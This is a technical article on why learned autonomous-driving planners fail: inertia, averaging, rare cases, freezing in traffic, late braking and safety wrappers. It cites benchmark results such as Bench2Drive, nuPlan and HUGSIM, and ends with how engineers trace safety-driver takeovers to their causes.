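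Codevilla and colleagues trained planners on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. They counted an inertia failure when a car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of data, probably because the extra hours added more similar examples of cars waiting.

Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem by making the network less dependent on the speed input. In an unfamiliar town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that speeding up to avoid this inertia can cause collisions.

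Codevilla and colleagues also trained two planners that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. One had more collisions with other vehicles, while the other often stopped when there was no danger and ran out of time. A company that retrains its planner on the same data could therefore see a different mix of takeovers.

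The fault can also begin before the car has fully stopped. According to *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), inertia makes a model halt whenever its speed is close to zero. For example, the car might slow to walking pace behind a cyclist, then stop on a clear road and not start again. A car that stalls because other traffic never leaves a gap can look similar, but the cause is different.

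### Relying on the car's own speed

For most of a normal drive, a good guess is that the driver will keep the current speed and direction. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) shows that this guess scores well, since a planner that used only the car's own motion matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes. The paper gives the dataset's imbalance as one reason. In figures collected by Look, a small network of this kind strayed 0.35 metres from the human path on average, compared with 0.66 metres for an earlier version of UniAD.

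Such a network can't stop for a pedestrian, because it has no information about pedestrians. A planner with cameras can rely on the same shortcut without engineers noticing. It would probably feel smooth to a safety driver until it had to do something new, when it would react late. The nuScenes result shows that open-loop tests reward this shortcut, but not how often planners with cameras use it on the road.

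### Steering for the next route point

Many research planners receive a target point, a position on the planned route some distance ahead. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) found that whether the planner received this point strongly affected how much of the route it completed and how often it left the route. The effect also appeared in a simpler design without lidar, so it doesn't seem to depend on one architecture. The planner steered towards the same side as the target point 92% of the time, but this is weak evidence that it relied on the point, since the expert did so 93% of the time.

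Steering towards a target point on the route can help a car that has drifted return to the route, which limits compounding error. But if the point lies beyond a bend, a car that steers straight for it cuts the corner. The safety driver would see the car turn too early, towards the kerb on a right turn or the oncoming lane on a left.

### Averaging two good manoeuvres

In similar left turns, suppose half of the recorded drivers go at 8 metres per second and half wait. If training penalises the squared error, the best single answer is the average, 4 metres per second:

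$$\tfrac{1}{2}(8-4)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0-4)^2 = 16$$

If half the drivers in the training data chose a speed of 8 and half chose 0, the average squared error is 32 for predicting either speed but only 16 for predicting 4. Training therefore pushes the planner toward a speed that no driver chose, and the car creeps into the path of an oncoming van. Codevilla and colleagues used the absolute error instead, which doesn't force the planner to average. With an even split, every speed from 0 to 8 gets the same penalty, and with an uneven split the majority's choice gets the lowest.

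The experimental evidence for this error is weaker than for copying or inertia. *Hidden Biases* tested a planner that could produce two paths and choose between them, and found that this made little difference. Part of the reason may be that navigation commands already specify whether the car should turn left or right.

Later planners usually generate many paths and select one. *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such planner, VeteranAD, which starts from 20 typical trajectories and adjusts them to the scene. It doesn't have to average different possible paths into one, but it can select the wrong path.

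### Neglecting rare cases

If emergency braking accounts for one recorded moment in 10,000, a planner that gets all of them wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, so training does little to correct those errors.

Codevilla and colleagues found signs of this in 2019. Their planner reacted better to vehicle models and colours that were common in the training data. In most conditions it also drove best with 10 hours of training data rather than 100, because the extra driving came from the same small town and added little variety. In familiar conditions it completed 97% of drives on empty streets and 42% in dense traffic. Rare situations account for only part of that drop, since crowded scenes are also harder in other ways.

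This may be the most dangerous of these errors for a safety driver, because a car can drive well for weeks and then, without warning, fail to react to an unusual vehicle.

### Why a good open-loop score can hide these errors

Open-loop tests can't reveal drift, because every input comes from the recorded drive. They also reward planners for copying what the human just did, because the past images and current speed reflect it.

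Averaging hides rare, large errors. Suppose a human brakes at 2 metres per second squared while the planner predicts constant speed. The predicted position is off by 1, 4 and 9 metres after one, two and three seconds, or 4.7 metres on average. If this happens at 2% of moments, it adds only 0.09 metres to the overall average error, about the same as the gap between UniAD's planner and Look's hybrid A\* planner on nuScenes.

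Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, lets researchers compare the two kinds of test. A route counts as a success if the car arrives in time without a traffic infraction. These figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Planner | Open-loop error | Closed-loop success |
|---|---|---|
| VeteranAD | 0.60 m | 33.9% |
| DriveTransformer | 0.62 m | 35.0% |
| UniAD-Base | 0.73 m | 16.4% |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 15.0% |
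| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 31.2% |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 m | 30.0% |
| AD-MLP | 3.64 m | 0% |

TCP-traj strayed more than twice as far from the recorded path as UniAD-Base but completed almost twice as many routes. ThinkTwice and TCP-traj also learned from the expert program's internal features, unlike the other five. Among those five, planners with smaller open-loop errors mostly completed more routes. Open-loop error may therefore help compare planners trained in similar ways, but it is unreliable across different training methods. AD-MLP, which uses only the car's motion and past path, completed no routes.

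Open-loop collision rates have problems too, because they can depend on how the test outlines the car. In Look's nuScenes test, the textbook planner with the smallest error had a collision rate of 0.14% when the test used the car's true outline, against 0.53% for UniAD's planner. With a coarser outline, the textbook planner's rate rose to 0.75% and UniAD's fell to 0.28%. Most of the textbook planner's extra collisions came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the coarse test misplaced its outline.

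### Where textbook planners beat learned ones

Closed-loop tests avoid these problems, but the results depend on the input each planner receives. Look's comparison includes tests with perfect perception and with the flawed perception of a learned model. Scores are out of 100.

| Test | What the planners received | Textbook | Learned | Learned with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, standard set, reactive traffic | True object positions and a detailed map | 90.4 | 82.8 (Diffusion Planner), 90.6 (CaRL) | 92.9 (Diffusion Planner) |
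| nuPlan, hard set, reactive traffic | The same | 79.3 | 69.2 (Diffusion Planner) | 82.0 (Diffusion Planner) |
| HUGSIM | UniAD's perception, without a detailed map | 41.8 | 32.0 (UniAD's planner) | Not tested |

Hybrids won both nuPlan tests. On HUGSIM, the textbook planner scored 18.8 points higher than UniAD's planner with standing cars and 17.8 points higher with oncoming ones. UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the textbook planner hit it in 13. When another car steered at the test car, the textbook planner had no advantage, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not include the move. It also left the route more often in turns, where UniAD's perception often missed the road that the car had to take.

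The textbook planner started more slowly, but greater caution doesn't seem to explain most of its advantage. Its gain was largest, at 14.6 points, in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed, and only 4.0 points where it was much slower. The advantage seems to come mainly from checking a planned path against obstacles, which imitation doesn't guarantee.

UniAD dates from 2023, and newer learned models do better. WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same 436 HUGSIM scenarios, ahead of the best textbook planner. WA-JEPA used its own perception, so its lead doesn't show that its planner was better. HUGSIM also doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane. It inserts only cars, so its scores provide little evidence of how planners handle pedestrians or cyclists.

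### How two recent planners fail

TrajWAM (Fang, Kezierbieke and colleagues, 2026) combines imitation with a second task, predicting how the scene will change if the car follows the expert's path. In a single run over the 220 Bench2Drive routes, it succeeded on 166 (75.5%), the highest rate in the paper's comparison. The next best planner reached 72.7%, which is well within TrajWAM's 95% interval of 69% to 81%, so the ranking is uncertain.

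Of the 54 failed runs, 24 reached the destination but broke a rule on the way. Of these, nine left the planned route, eight hit a vehicle, five drove outside their lane, one ran a red light and one hit part of the scenery. The other 30 didn't finish. Twelve of them left the route, twelve ran out of time, five got blocked and one ended in a software crash.

Across all 54 routes, the most frequent problem was leaving the route (21), followed by vehicle collisions (13) and running out of time (12). A route can have more than one problem, and at least five of the 13 collisions happened on routes that Fang and colleagues classed under another outcome.

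This order may not match the order of takeovers in a real car. A safety driver might let a car take a wrong but safe turn, but would take over before a collision. The counts also don't show which learning error caused each failure. A car that runs out of time might have an inertia problem or be waiting for a gap in traffic. TrajWAM receives past images, the car's own motion and a route instruction, so it has the inputs for several of the old shortcuts. Freezing its past images, as in the 2022 test, would show whether it copies.

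Recent planners can also still fail to move again after stopping. Fang and colleagues chose one night-time route on which DeepSight, another 2026 planner, stood at a junction until the simulator ended the drive, while TrajWAM got through.

TrajWAM has a high average but is weak at emergency braking. It succeeded on 65.0% of the emergency-braking routes, against 78.3% for DeepSight and 83.1% for the best planner in the comparison. It is also much too slow for a real car. It takes a median of 3.5 seconds to produce a plan on a high-end graphics card, and a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 35 metres in that time.

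The three VeteranAD failures that Zhang and colleagues show all involve choosing or following a path. On recorded drives, the planner once picked the wrong road and once planned an imprecise right turn. In a closed-loop test, it veered off the road while turning right. Zhang and colleagues suggest navigation instructions for the first problem, better use of lane directions for the second, and traffic rules or other hand-written constraints for the third. Three selected examples can't show how common these failures are, but they fit TrajWAM's results, where leaving the route was also the main problem.

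### What closed-loop training and more data change

Changes in training can reduce these errors. Closed-loop training makes the planner deal with its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, if the reward includes progress, a car that stays stopped at a green light receives little reward.

On nuPlan's standard set with reactive traffic, CaRL, a 2025 planner trained by reinforcement learning, scored 90.6, while Diffusion Planner, which learns by imitation, scored 82.8 without rules. When traffic didn't react, the gap was much smaller, at 91.3 against 89.9. This fits the idea that imitation works least well when the car's actions influence other traffic. But the two planners differ in more than their training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

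Planners that learn by imitation have improved too. In Fang and colleagues' Bench2Drive table, the best planner from 2022 succeeded on 15% of routes and the best from 2023 on 33%. SimLingo reached 66.8% in 2025. TrajWAM still learns to drive by matching an expert, and it completed nine more routes than the same starting model trained further on planning alone. On a smaller set of 120 routes, TrajWAM's gain in driving score held for two random seeds, but its gain in completed routes was too small to rule out chance. Some of the progress since 2024 may come from designing planners around the 220 routes that researchers have used since then.

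Having an expert label the states that a planner reaches on its own has helped less than the theoretical bounds might suggest. In the 2021 CARLA tests, DAgger used 120,000 expert labels but raised the success rate of the planner that takes past images as input only from 33.0% to 35.2%. Giving more weight in training to moments when the action changes worked better and needed no extra driving. DAgger is designed to correct drift, but a planner can probably keep copying the last action even when its training data include more of its own mistakes.

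More data helps if it adds new situations. The 2019 planners often got worse when trained on more hours of driving from one simulated town. In 2026, by contrast, additional simulated data raised the HUGSIM score of a planner called DriveZero from 42.6 to 48.7, according to figures collected in Look. Its score rose from 16.0 to 24.7 on the hard scenarios but fell slightly, from 28.7 to 27.6, on the most extreme ones, where most of the inserted cars steer at the test car.

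## Planner errors in dealing with other road users

Some planner errors come from how the planner handles other road users rather than from how it learns. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians respond to what the car does, but many planners don't account for this. They forecast where everyone else will go, treat the forecast as fixed and plan a path around it. Engineers call this design predict-then-plan.

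### How a car runs out of safe paths

A predict-then-plan system treats every forecast position as occupied, with a margin that grows over time because later positions are less certain. It then looks for a path through the space that remains, and if it finds none, it usually brakes.

Suppose the car has to pass between two pedestrians standing 6 metres apart on a narrow street. The forecast allows each of them to move half a metre towards the middle every second, so after $t$ seconds the free width is $6 - t$ metres. The car needs 3 metres, including its margins, so it has a path only if it can get through within three seconds. If it is four seconds away, it stops. A tenth of a second later it forecasts again and still finds no path, because the pedestrians haven't moved and setting off from rest takes at least as long as before. The car can wait there indefinitely, even though both pedestrians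 would have let it through.

In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), a paper about robots that move through crowds, Trautman and Krause named this failure the freezing robot problem. They argued that better forecasts of each person separately wouldn't solve it. People in a dense crowd make room only when someone starts to move through, so even a perfect forecast of where they would walk without the robot can leave it no room.

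The alternative is to model how others will respond to the car's own move. Let $x$ be the car's plan, $y$ the movements of the other road users, $h$ what the car has observed so far and $C$ the cost of the outcome. Predict-then-plan solves

$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid h)}\,[C(x,y)]$$

while a response-aware planner solves

$$\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid h,\,x)}\,[C(x,y)]$$

The only change is that the forecast now depends on $x$. Suppose oncoming vans slow down for 20% of the cars that wait at the line and for 80% of those that have started to turn. A predict-then-plan system that uses the 20% figure for both plans will overestimate the danger of turning.

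Response-aware planners can mistake effect for cause. In recordings, drivers often start a turn because they have seen a van slow down. A model trained on those recordings can learn instead that vans slow down because cars turn. It will then expect a van to give way to a turn that no careful driver would have started.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, measured how often a planner has no acceptable path when it allows for less likely movements by other road users. Their software checks each candidate path against the most likely movement of every other road user. It found no acceptable path in 11.2% of the simulated moments they examined. When they also required clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share rose to 22.6%. They kept the less demanding check, although it ignores these less likely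 movements.

When their software has no path, it follows the middle of the planned route at the car's current speed, subject to a radar-based limit, rather than automatically stopping the car. A stationary car would presumably stay where it is.

### How long a left turn can take

A planner with a perfect view of the junction can still wait a long time if it demands a large gap. Suppose oncoming vehicles pass at an average rate of $q$ per second, at random and independently of each other, and the car turns as soon as it has a gap of at least $\tau$ seconds. A gap is long enough with probability $e^{-q\tau}$, so the car refuses $e^{q\tau} - 1$ gaps on average before it accepts one. The refused gaps have a mean length of

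$$\frac{1}{q} - \frac{\tau}{e^{q\tau}-1}$$

and multiplying the two gives the mean wait:

$$W = \frac{e^{q\tau} - q\tau - 1}{q}$$

The left turn in the earlier example takes 5 seconds. A planner that requires a 6-second gap therefore has 1 second to spare, while one that requires 8 seconds has 3.

| Oncoming vehicles per hour | Gap demanded | Chance of going at once | Gaps refused, on average | Mean wait |
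|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 6 s | 22% | 3.5 | 8 s |
| 900 | 8 s | 14% | 6.4 | 18 s |
| 1,800 | 6 s | 5% | 19 | 32 s |
| 1,800 | 8 s | 2% | 54 | 99 s |

The same two seconds of extra margin add about 10 seconds of delay on the quieter road and 67 on the busier one. A planner tuned on quiet streets can therefore seem sensible there but stuck downtown, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

Several of the formula's assumptions fail in real traffic. Vehicles in one lane can't follow each other arbitrarily closely, and 1,800 an hour is near the most a single lane can carry, so that figure suits two lanes combined. Upstream traffic lights release vehicles in bunches, and the longer gaps between bunches usually shorten the wait. The formula also assumes that nobody slows down to let the car in, that no pedestrians are crossing the side street, and that the car demands the same gap however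 long it has waited, whereas people tend to accept shorter gaps as they lose patience. A learned planner may have no stated $\tau$, but engineers can estimate one from the gaps it accepts and refuses.

### Counting on another driver to yield

A planner can avoid these waits by entering gaps that are too short and relying on the other driver to brake. In the earlier example, the van is 55 metres away at 50 km/h and will arrive in four seconds, one second before the car has finished turning. If the van's driver brakes at once, gentle braking of 1.2 metres per second squared is just enough to avoid a collision. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the required braking rises to 2.4 metres per second squared. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds, it rises to 4.6, which is hard braking. If the driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake in time, they collide.

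Recorded human driving contains many turns through short gaps in traffic, and most end well because the other driver is paying attention. The recording shows the turn and the outcome but may not show what made the turning driver confident, such as eye contact or a wave. A planner that imitates the turn can accept the same short gap without that evidence.

Engineers can easily misjudge this error in simulation. A planner tested against a van that never reacts is penalised for turns that real drivers would accommodate without trouble, and if the van always brakes in time, engineers can't see which turns depend on the other driver's attention. A more useful simulator would vary the van driver's reaction time and include some drivers who don't react at all.

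### Switching between going and waiting

A planner that makes a new plan ten times a second can change its decision just as often. Suppose a car is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming van, and its planner starts the turn whenever the forecast gives the van at least a 50% chance of leaving the road before the junction. As the van approaches, the estimate goes from 48% to 53%, then to 49% and 52%. The car starts, brakes, starts again and ends up with its nose in the oncoming lane. Each plan was reasonable given its forecast, but the sequence is worse than either completing the turn or waiting. The van's driver may hesitate too, which makes the next forecast less certain.

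One remedy is to set two thresholds, so that the car starts only above, say, 60% and gives up only below 30%. The drawback is that it will keep following a plan for slightly longer after the evidence has turned against it. Hu and colleagues include the previous plan among the new candidates, which serves a similar purpose.

Counting how often the plan changes would exaggerate how much the car wavers. When Hu and colleagues doubled their planner's search time, the chosen path changed in 51.8% of cases. In those cases, the first point on the path moved by a median of only 14 millimetres, because most of the difference was near the end of the three-second plan. The experiment varied the search time rather than the traffic, so it doesn't show how often the car would waver at a junction.

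### Late reactions to braking and cut-ins

A learned planner may be slow to react when the car ahead brakes, because the braking is at first hard to distinguish from ordinary variation and because continuing as before was nearly always right in its training data. At 10 metres per second, the planner's car travels 5 metres during each half-second of delay.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They took recorded traffic scenes, changed one vehicle's motion so that it braked ahead of the test car or cut in front of it, and ran each planner in closed loop. The tests used no simulated sensors, so a planner couldn't fail because a camera had missed the other vehicle.

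A failure in such a test means little if no driver could have avoided the crash, so Zeng and colleagues define which cases count as avoidable. They assume the car continues exactly as before until 0.6 seconds after the other vehicle's move becomes observable. Braking by a vehicle ahead counts as observable from the moment its deceleration exceeds 2 metres per second squared, provided it stays above that level for 0.4 seconds. A case is avoidable if, after those 0.6 seconds, the car could physically follow some path that stays on the road and avoids contact with all other road users. The definition disregards collisions in which another vehicle hits the car from behind.

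That path could rely on knowing what the other vehicle does next, which no driver knows. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tried having the car brake steadily in its lane, a simple response that needs no such knowledge. This avoided a collision in all 284 valid cases of their main set, with a deceleration of at most 2.0 metres per second squared, which is ordinary braking.

Each test had a lighter and a harder version. In the lighter lead-braking version, the leader brakes just enough that a car which didn't react would hit it. In the harder one, the leader brakes to a standstill, and by the time the car may respond, stopping behind it requires a deceleration of more than 4 metres per second squared, according to a formula that includes a safety distance. Avoiding contact requires less, with a median of 2.0 in the harder nuScenes braking cases. The harder cut-in works the same way, with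 the other vehicle braking to a standstill once it is in the lane.

| Test | Cases | Planner | Failed, lighter version | Failed, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes, CommonRoad recordings | 82 | Flow Planner | 14% | 57% |
| | | Diffusion Planner | 9% | 28% |
| Leader brakes, nuScenes | 64 | Flow Planner | 13% | 42% |
| | | Diffusion Planner | 8% | 11% |
| Cut-in, nuScenes | 62 | Flow Planner | 9% | 58% |
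| | | Diffusion Planner | 2% | 15% |

A planner fails if it is at fault in a collision or leaves the drivable area. Nearly all the failures in the harder CommonRoad test were collisions with the braking vehicle ahead. The lighter version also adds braking, so for a baseline of normal driving, Zeng and colleagues ran unaltered scenes from a wider mix of situations. The planners failed on 0% to 4% of these scenes.

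Both planners therefore drove well in ordinary scenes and much worse when they had to brake firmly. Flow Planner in particular hit lead vehicles that it could have avoided by braking steadily. Zeng and colleagues built the cases to be difficult and kept only those that passed their checks, so the percentages are not accident rates. Diffusion Planner had also learned from nuPlan, a different set of recordings, but its low failure rate on unaltered scenes suggests that unfamiliar roads explain little of the result.

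### Pedestrians who wait and vehicles that stand

A planner that treats a waiting pedestrian as a fixed object may turn across the crossing just as the person steps out. The opposite error is to predict that the person is always about to step out, which keeps the car from turning for as long as they stand there.

*MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines one possible source of the first error. Some planners forecast the scene partly from the differences between recent frames. Anything that stays the same cancels out, so a pedestrian standing at the kerb or a stopped van blocking the junction adds little to that part of the forecast. The planner still receives information about them through a separate input showing the current scene, but it may use that information poorly.

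MOVER divides the scene into eight overlapping regions and learns how much weight to give each. During training, it removes one past frame and measures how much the description of each region changes. It gives more weight to regions that depend on the past but show little recent movement. Li and colleagues compared MOVER on nuScenes with the same planner when it learned the weights from the driving task alone. The table gives the reduction in open-loop error three seconds ahead.

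| Situation | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Waiting pedestrians, stopped vehicles at junctions, partly hidden road users | 0.12 to 0.14 m (11–14%) |
| Road users in strong motion | 0.17 m (12%) |
| Background with little change | 0.07 m (7%) |

The planner improved about as much around moving road users as around still ones, so the results don't support the idea that MOVER mainly helps with people who wait. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. In their examples of a waiting pedestrian and a stopped vehicle, the relevant regions received weights of 0.131 and 0.117, close to the 0.125 of an equal split. The method seems to help mostly by improving training in general.

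In closed-loop tests across three training runs, BridgeDrive-LEAD, one of the best planners on Bench2Drive, scored 0.60 points out of 100 higher with MOVER than with equal weights. The 95% interval is −0.47 to 1.67, so the gain could be chance. The breakdown by type of interaction is more informative, though its figures for MOVER come from a single training run.

| Interaction | VAD (2023) | BridgeDrive-LEAD | With MOVER |
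|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 24% | 96% | 100% |
| Merging | 8% | 76% | 85% |
| Emergency braking | 19% | 97% | 95% |
| Giving way | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Traffic signs | 19% | 93% | 92% |

Planners have become much better at most of these tasks since 2023, but not at giving way. SimLingo has the best score for giving way among the planners that Li and colleagues list, at 53%.

### Emergency vehicles

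Bench2Drive's giving-way category tests both yielding to an emergency vehicle and making room for an oncoming vehicle that strays into the car's lane. Scores from single runs are all multiples of 10%, which suggests the category has only about ten routes. A planner that scores 50% might fail every time at one of the two tasks, so the score doesn't show how well it yields to an emergency vehicle.

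Learned planners are likely to have trouble with ambulances, which are rare in recorded driving and so get little weight in training. The right response often breaks normal driving habits, such as staying in the lane or moving off when the light turns green. Nearby drivers are also harder to predict, because they are pulling aside too. A planner that finds no safe path will tend to stop where it is, which may block the ambulance.

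### Braking harder than necessary

A car may brake harder than necessary because the planner reacts to a false object, treats an unlikely forecast as certain, or detects a real hazard too late to brake gently. It may also do so because a safety rule is too crude for the situation.

Hu and colleagues' speed limit shows how that last cause works. When the radar detects something ahead that is getting closer, the software finds the highest speed $v$ from which the car could stop in the distance $d$, in metres:

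$$0.4v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4} \le d - 2$$

The first term is the distance covered in 0.4 seconds of reaction time, the second is the braking distance at 4 metres per second squared, and the 2 is a safety distance in metres. The rule treats the object as stationary. A car travelling at 8.5 metres per second, 10 metres behind a bus travelling at 8, is therefore limited to about 6.6, even though it is gaining on the bus by only half a metre per second. The lower limit makes a collision with the bus less likely, but slowing down to meet it endangers the motorcyclist behind the car.

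How the car brakes also matters. Hu and colleagues replaced a simpler controller with one that brakes in proportion to how far the car exceeds its target speed. Braking became smoother, with the average change in brake command while moving falling from 0.101 to 0.042. Collisions per kilometre fell from 4.98 to 3.18, though the new controller also included the radar limit.

### Correcting a learned plan before the car follows it

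Correcting the learned planner's output, without changing the planner itself, might fix several of these errors. Hu and colleagues' software does this in simulation. It starts from the learned path and searches for a better one, rewarding progress along the route and penalising closeness to other road users. It then rejects candidates that would come within 5 centimetres of the forecast position of a vehicle or pedestrian.

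On the 220 Bench2Drive routes, the refinement raised VAD's average route completion from 55.7% to 71.5% and cut collisions from 117 to 97. On one route, VAD without it produced a plan of zero length and held the brake until time ran out. With the refinement, the car was travelling at 6.1 metres per second at the same moment, and it finished the route.

Tests on 36 routes with parts of the system removed showed what each part contributed. Without the final check against forecasts, collisions rose from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance. Removing the reward for progress cut collisions from 10 to 2, but the car completed only 15 routes instead of 22. Hu and colleagues caution that a stalled car may have fewer collisions only because it never reaches the difficult part of the route. The system is also too slow for a real car at present. The planner and the refinement together take about 230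 milliseconds per step, but the simulation needs a new command every 50 milliseconds.

Motional, which develops robotaxis, has tried the same idea on real cars in Las Vegas. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes a wrapper that turns a rough path from any planner into one that a car can drive. The wrapper fits a smooth curve through the planner's waypoints, then works out how far along the curve, and how far to the side, each obstacle and each forecast road user will be. These positions limit where the car may be at each moment, and an optimiser finds a comfortable motion within those limits that stays close to the original plan.

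The wrapper has several settings. "Map" keeps the car within the road edges and clear of fixed obstacles but doesn't account for anything that moves. "Stay-behind" also makes the car yield to anything forecast to cross its path. "Stay-ahead" lets the car go first if the planner's timing puts it in front.

Heim and colleagues tested the wrapper with Urban Driver, a planner that learns by imitation. In 1,602 simulated scenarios of 30 seconds each, Map averaged 0.063 front collisions per scenario, Stay-behind 0.010 and Stay-ahead 0.008. The distance travelled fell from 214 metres with Map to 112 with Stay-behind and 136 with Stay-ahead. Sudden accelerations and decelerations more than tripled. Heim and colleagues suspected that the wrapper was giving the optimiser contradictory goals, such as braking for an obstacle while keeping up with a plan that accelerates. When they dropped the goal of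 matching the plan's timing, Stay-ahead covered 183 metres but had 0.019 collisions per scenario.

They then staged 8 scenarios of following another car and 9 cut-ins on a private track, with a safety driver on board.

| Setting | Distance | Time | Takeovers to prevent a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 264 m | 75 s | 2 |
| Stay-behind | 1,327 m | 378 s | 0 |
| Stay-ahead | 1,834 m | 638 s | 0 |

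Both takeovers happened because Urban Driver failed to stop for the vehicle ahead while the wrapper was ignoring moving vehicles. A simulated replay confirmed that Urban Driver's path would have led to a collision and that Stay-behind would have prevented it. When the team repeated the scenarios with Stay-behind, the car stopped safely.

Overall, the car slowed or stopped successfully in all 9 cut-ins and in 6 of 8 following scenarios. The two failures may well be the two takeovers, though Heim and colleagues don't say so. If they are, the 6 of 8 figure understates how well the full wrapper did.

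Heim and colleagues decided not to take Urban Driver onto public roads because its driving was uncomfortable and, after stopping, it repeatedly produced plans in which the car stayed where it was. They attribute these problems to causes unrelated to the wrapper, which is plausible because the wrapper is designed to preserve the planner's intended behavior. The failure to move off resembles the inertia problem of other imitation planners, but they don't identify its cause. With the full wrapper, Urban Driver had needed no takeovers to prevent a collision, so a count of those takeovers alone would not have revealed these problems.

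The team did test a hand-written planner on public roads with the same wrapper. It drove in the pick-up and drop-off areas of casinos, among pedestrians, parked cars and traffic cones, and needed no safety-related takeovers. But it covered only 641 metres in 7,022 seconds, an average of about 0.3 km/h, so it must have been creeping or stopped for most of that time. By the rule of three, no safety-related takeovers in 641 metres is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 214 metres.

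Wrappers also make takeovers harder to interpret. If the wrapper corrects a dangerous plan, the safety driver has no reason to take over, and the planner's error doesn't appear in the disengagement count. Heim and colleagues suggest looking for such errors by comparing the planner's original path with the one the car drove.

### Caution and progress

Most of the changes that made these planners safer also made them slower. The table shows the results side by side, but the tests and measures differ.

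| Change | Collisions or failures | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and colleagues: Urban Driver from Map to Stay-ahead | 0.063 to 0.008 per scenario | 214 m to 136 m |
| Hu and colleagues: removing the reward for progress | 3.18 to 0.79 per km | 22 to 15 routes completed |
| Hu and colleagues: refinement added to DriveTransformer, 11 routes | 20 to 5 | 85% to 71% of route completed |
| Hu and colleagues: refinement added to VAD, 220 routes | 117 to 97 | 56% to 72% of route completed |
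| Zeng and colleagues: training examples that keep a 1.5-second headway | 34.0% to 26.7% of critical cases | Down by 2.6 points |

VAD is the exception because it performed so poorly before the refinement. It often stalled and collided, so the refinement could reduce both. DriveTransformer already completed most of its route, and the refinement made it safer but reduced its progress.

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) reports another exception. In a simulated junction with one other vehicle, a generative model proposes sensor errors that could lead to a crash, and the planner keeps as far as it can from the other vehicle's positions in the 40 most dangerous outcomes. The planner collided 11 times in 130,000 runs, compared with 29 for a standard car-following formula, and arrived late slightly less often.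 But both planners were late in more than 85% of runs, so the test provides little evidence about whether a car can be both safe and prompt.

One reason for caution is that forecasts are sometimes wrong. Waiting delays the car by seconds, whereas a crash can injure people who never chose to share the road with a test vehicle. Caution can also sacrifice little progress. In Zeng and colleagues' training experiment, the planner that had learned to keep a longer headway lost 2.6 percentage points of the distance a human driver would have covered, but it failed on about a fifth fewer critical cases and on fewer ordinary ones.

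Those who favour progress can reply that standing still also carries risk. A car that stops without an obvious reason is more likely to be hit from behind, and the drivers stuck behind it may overtake where they shouldn't. Hesitant cars are also harder for other people to predict. As Hu and colleagues' result shows, collision counts make a timid planner look better than it is, because it avoids the hard part of the journey rather than driving it well.

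Much of the disagreement is about how much waiting is justified to avoid one crash. Suppose, for illustration, that demanding an 8-second gap instead of a 6-second one prevents one collision in every 100,000 left turns. With 900 oncoming vehicles an hour, the formula then gives about 270 hours of extra waiting per collision avoided, and with 1,800 it gives about 1,860. Most people would accept either amount to prevent a serious injury. To prevent a scraped bumper, 1,860 hours seems excessive, especially if the waiting car sometimes blocks a bus.

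In city driving, varying the safety margin therefore makes more sense than fixing it. The planner should require a larger gap where visibility is poor or oncoming traffic is fast, and a smaller one where visibility is good and a collision would be minor. Better forecasts help more than adjusting the margin, because a planner that can predict which van will slow down doesn't have to wait for all of them or risk pulling out in front of one that might not.

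## Tracing a takeover to its cause and correcting the planner

A takeover log shows what the car did and when the safety driver acted, but it rarely shows why. To find the cause, engineers choose a time window, reconstruct the scene, check the perception and the map, replay the planner with corrected inputs, and simulate the seconds after the takeover. They can then decide whether the planner, another component or the driver's caution caused the takeover, though any of these steps can lead them to the wrong cause.

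### Fixing the window and rebuilding the scene

The recording should start before the planner's first mistake. In the left turn across the oncoming van, the driver brakes when the car is already moving, but the planner chose to go a second or two earlier, and it may already have approached the junction too fast. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng et al., 2026) describes production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that save 30 seconds of data before and after every takeover. With a long recording, engineers are less likely to miss the cause, but they will also find more harmless oddities that they can mistake for it. They should time the takeover from the driver's first touch of a control, not from the disengagement.

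Engineers can rebuild the scene most quickly from the car's own list of road users, with their positions and speeds, but they need the raw camera and lidar data as well. If the perception software missed a cyclist, the cyclist won't appear in a scene rebuilt from the list alone, and the planner will look as if it drove sensibly along an empty lane.

Ren and colleagues rebuilt scenes at the sensor level with 4D Gaussian splatting, which turns a recording into a moving three-dimensional scene. Software can then render what the cameras and lidar would have picked up from a slightly different position. The rendering tends to get worse as the simulated car moves further from the recorded path, so a strange decision by the planner far from that path may be a response to rendering errors.

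### Checking perception, the map and the controls

Next, engineers compare the object list with the raw data. They check whether and when each road user appeared on the list, and whether its type, position and speed were right. They also check the map for changes it missed, such as a moved stop line or a closed lane.

Hindsight can make a hazard seem easier to detect than it was. Someone who has watched a cyclist come out from behind a van can go back two seconds and find a few pixels of wheel that no system could reasonably have recognised. It is fair to judge the system only by what its sensors could have revealed at the time.

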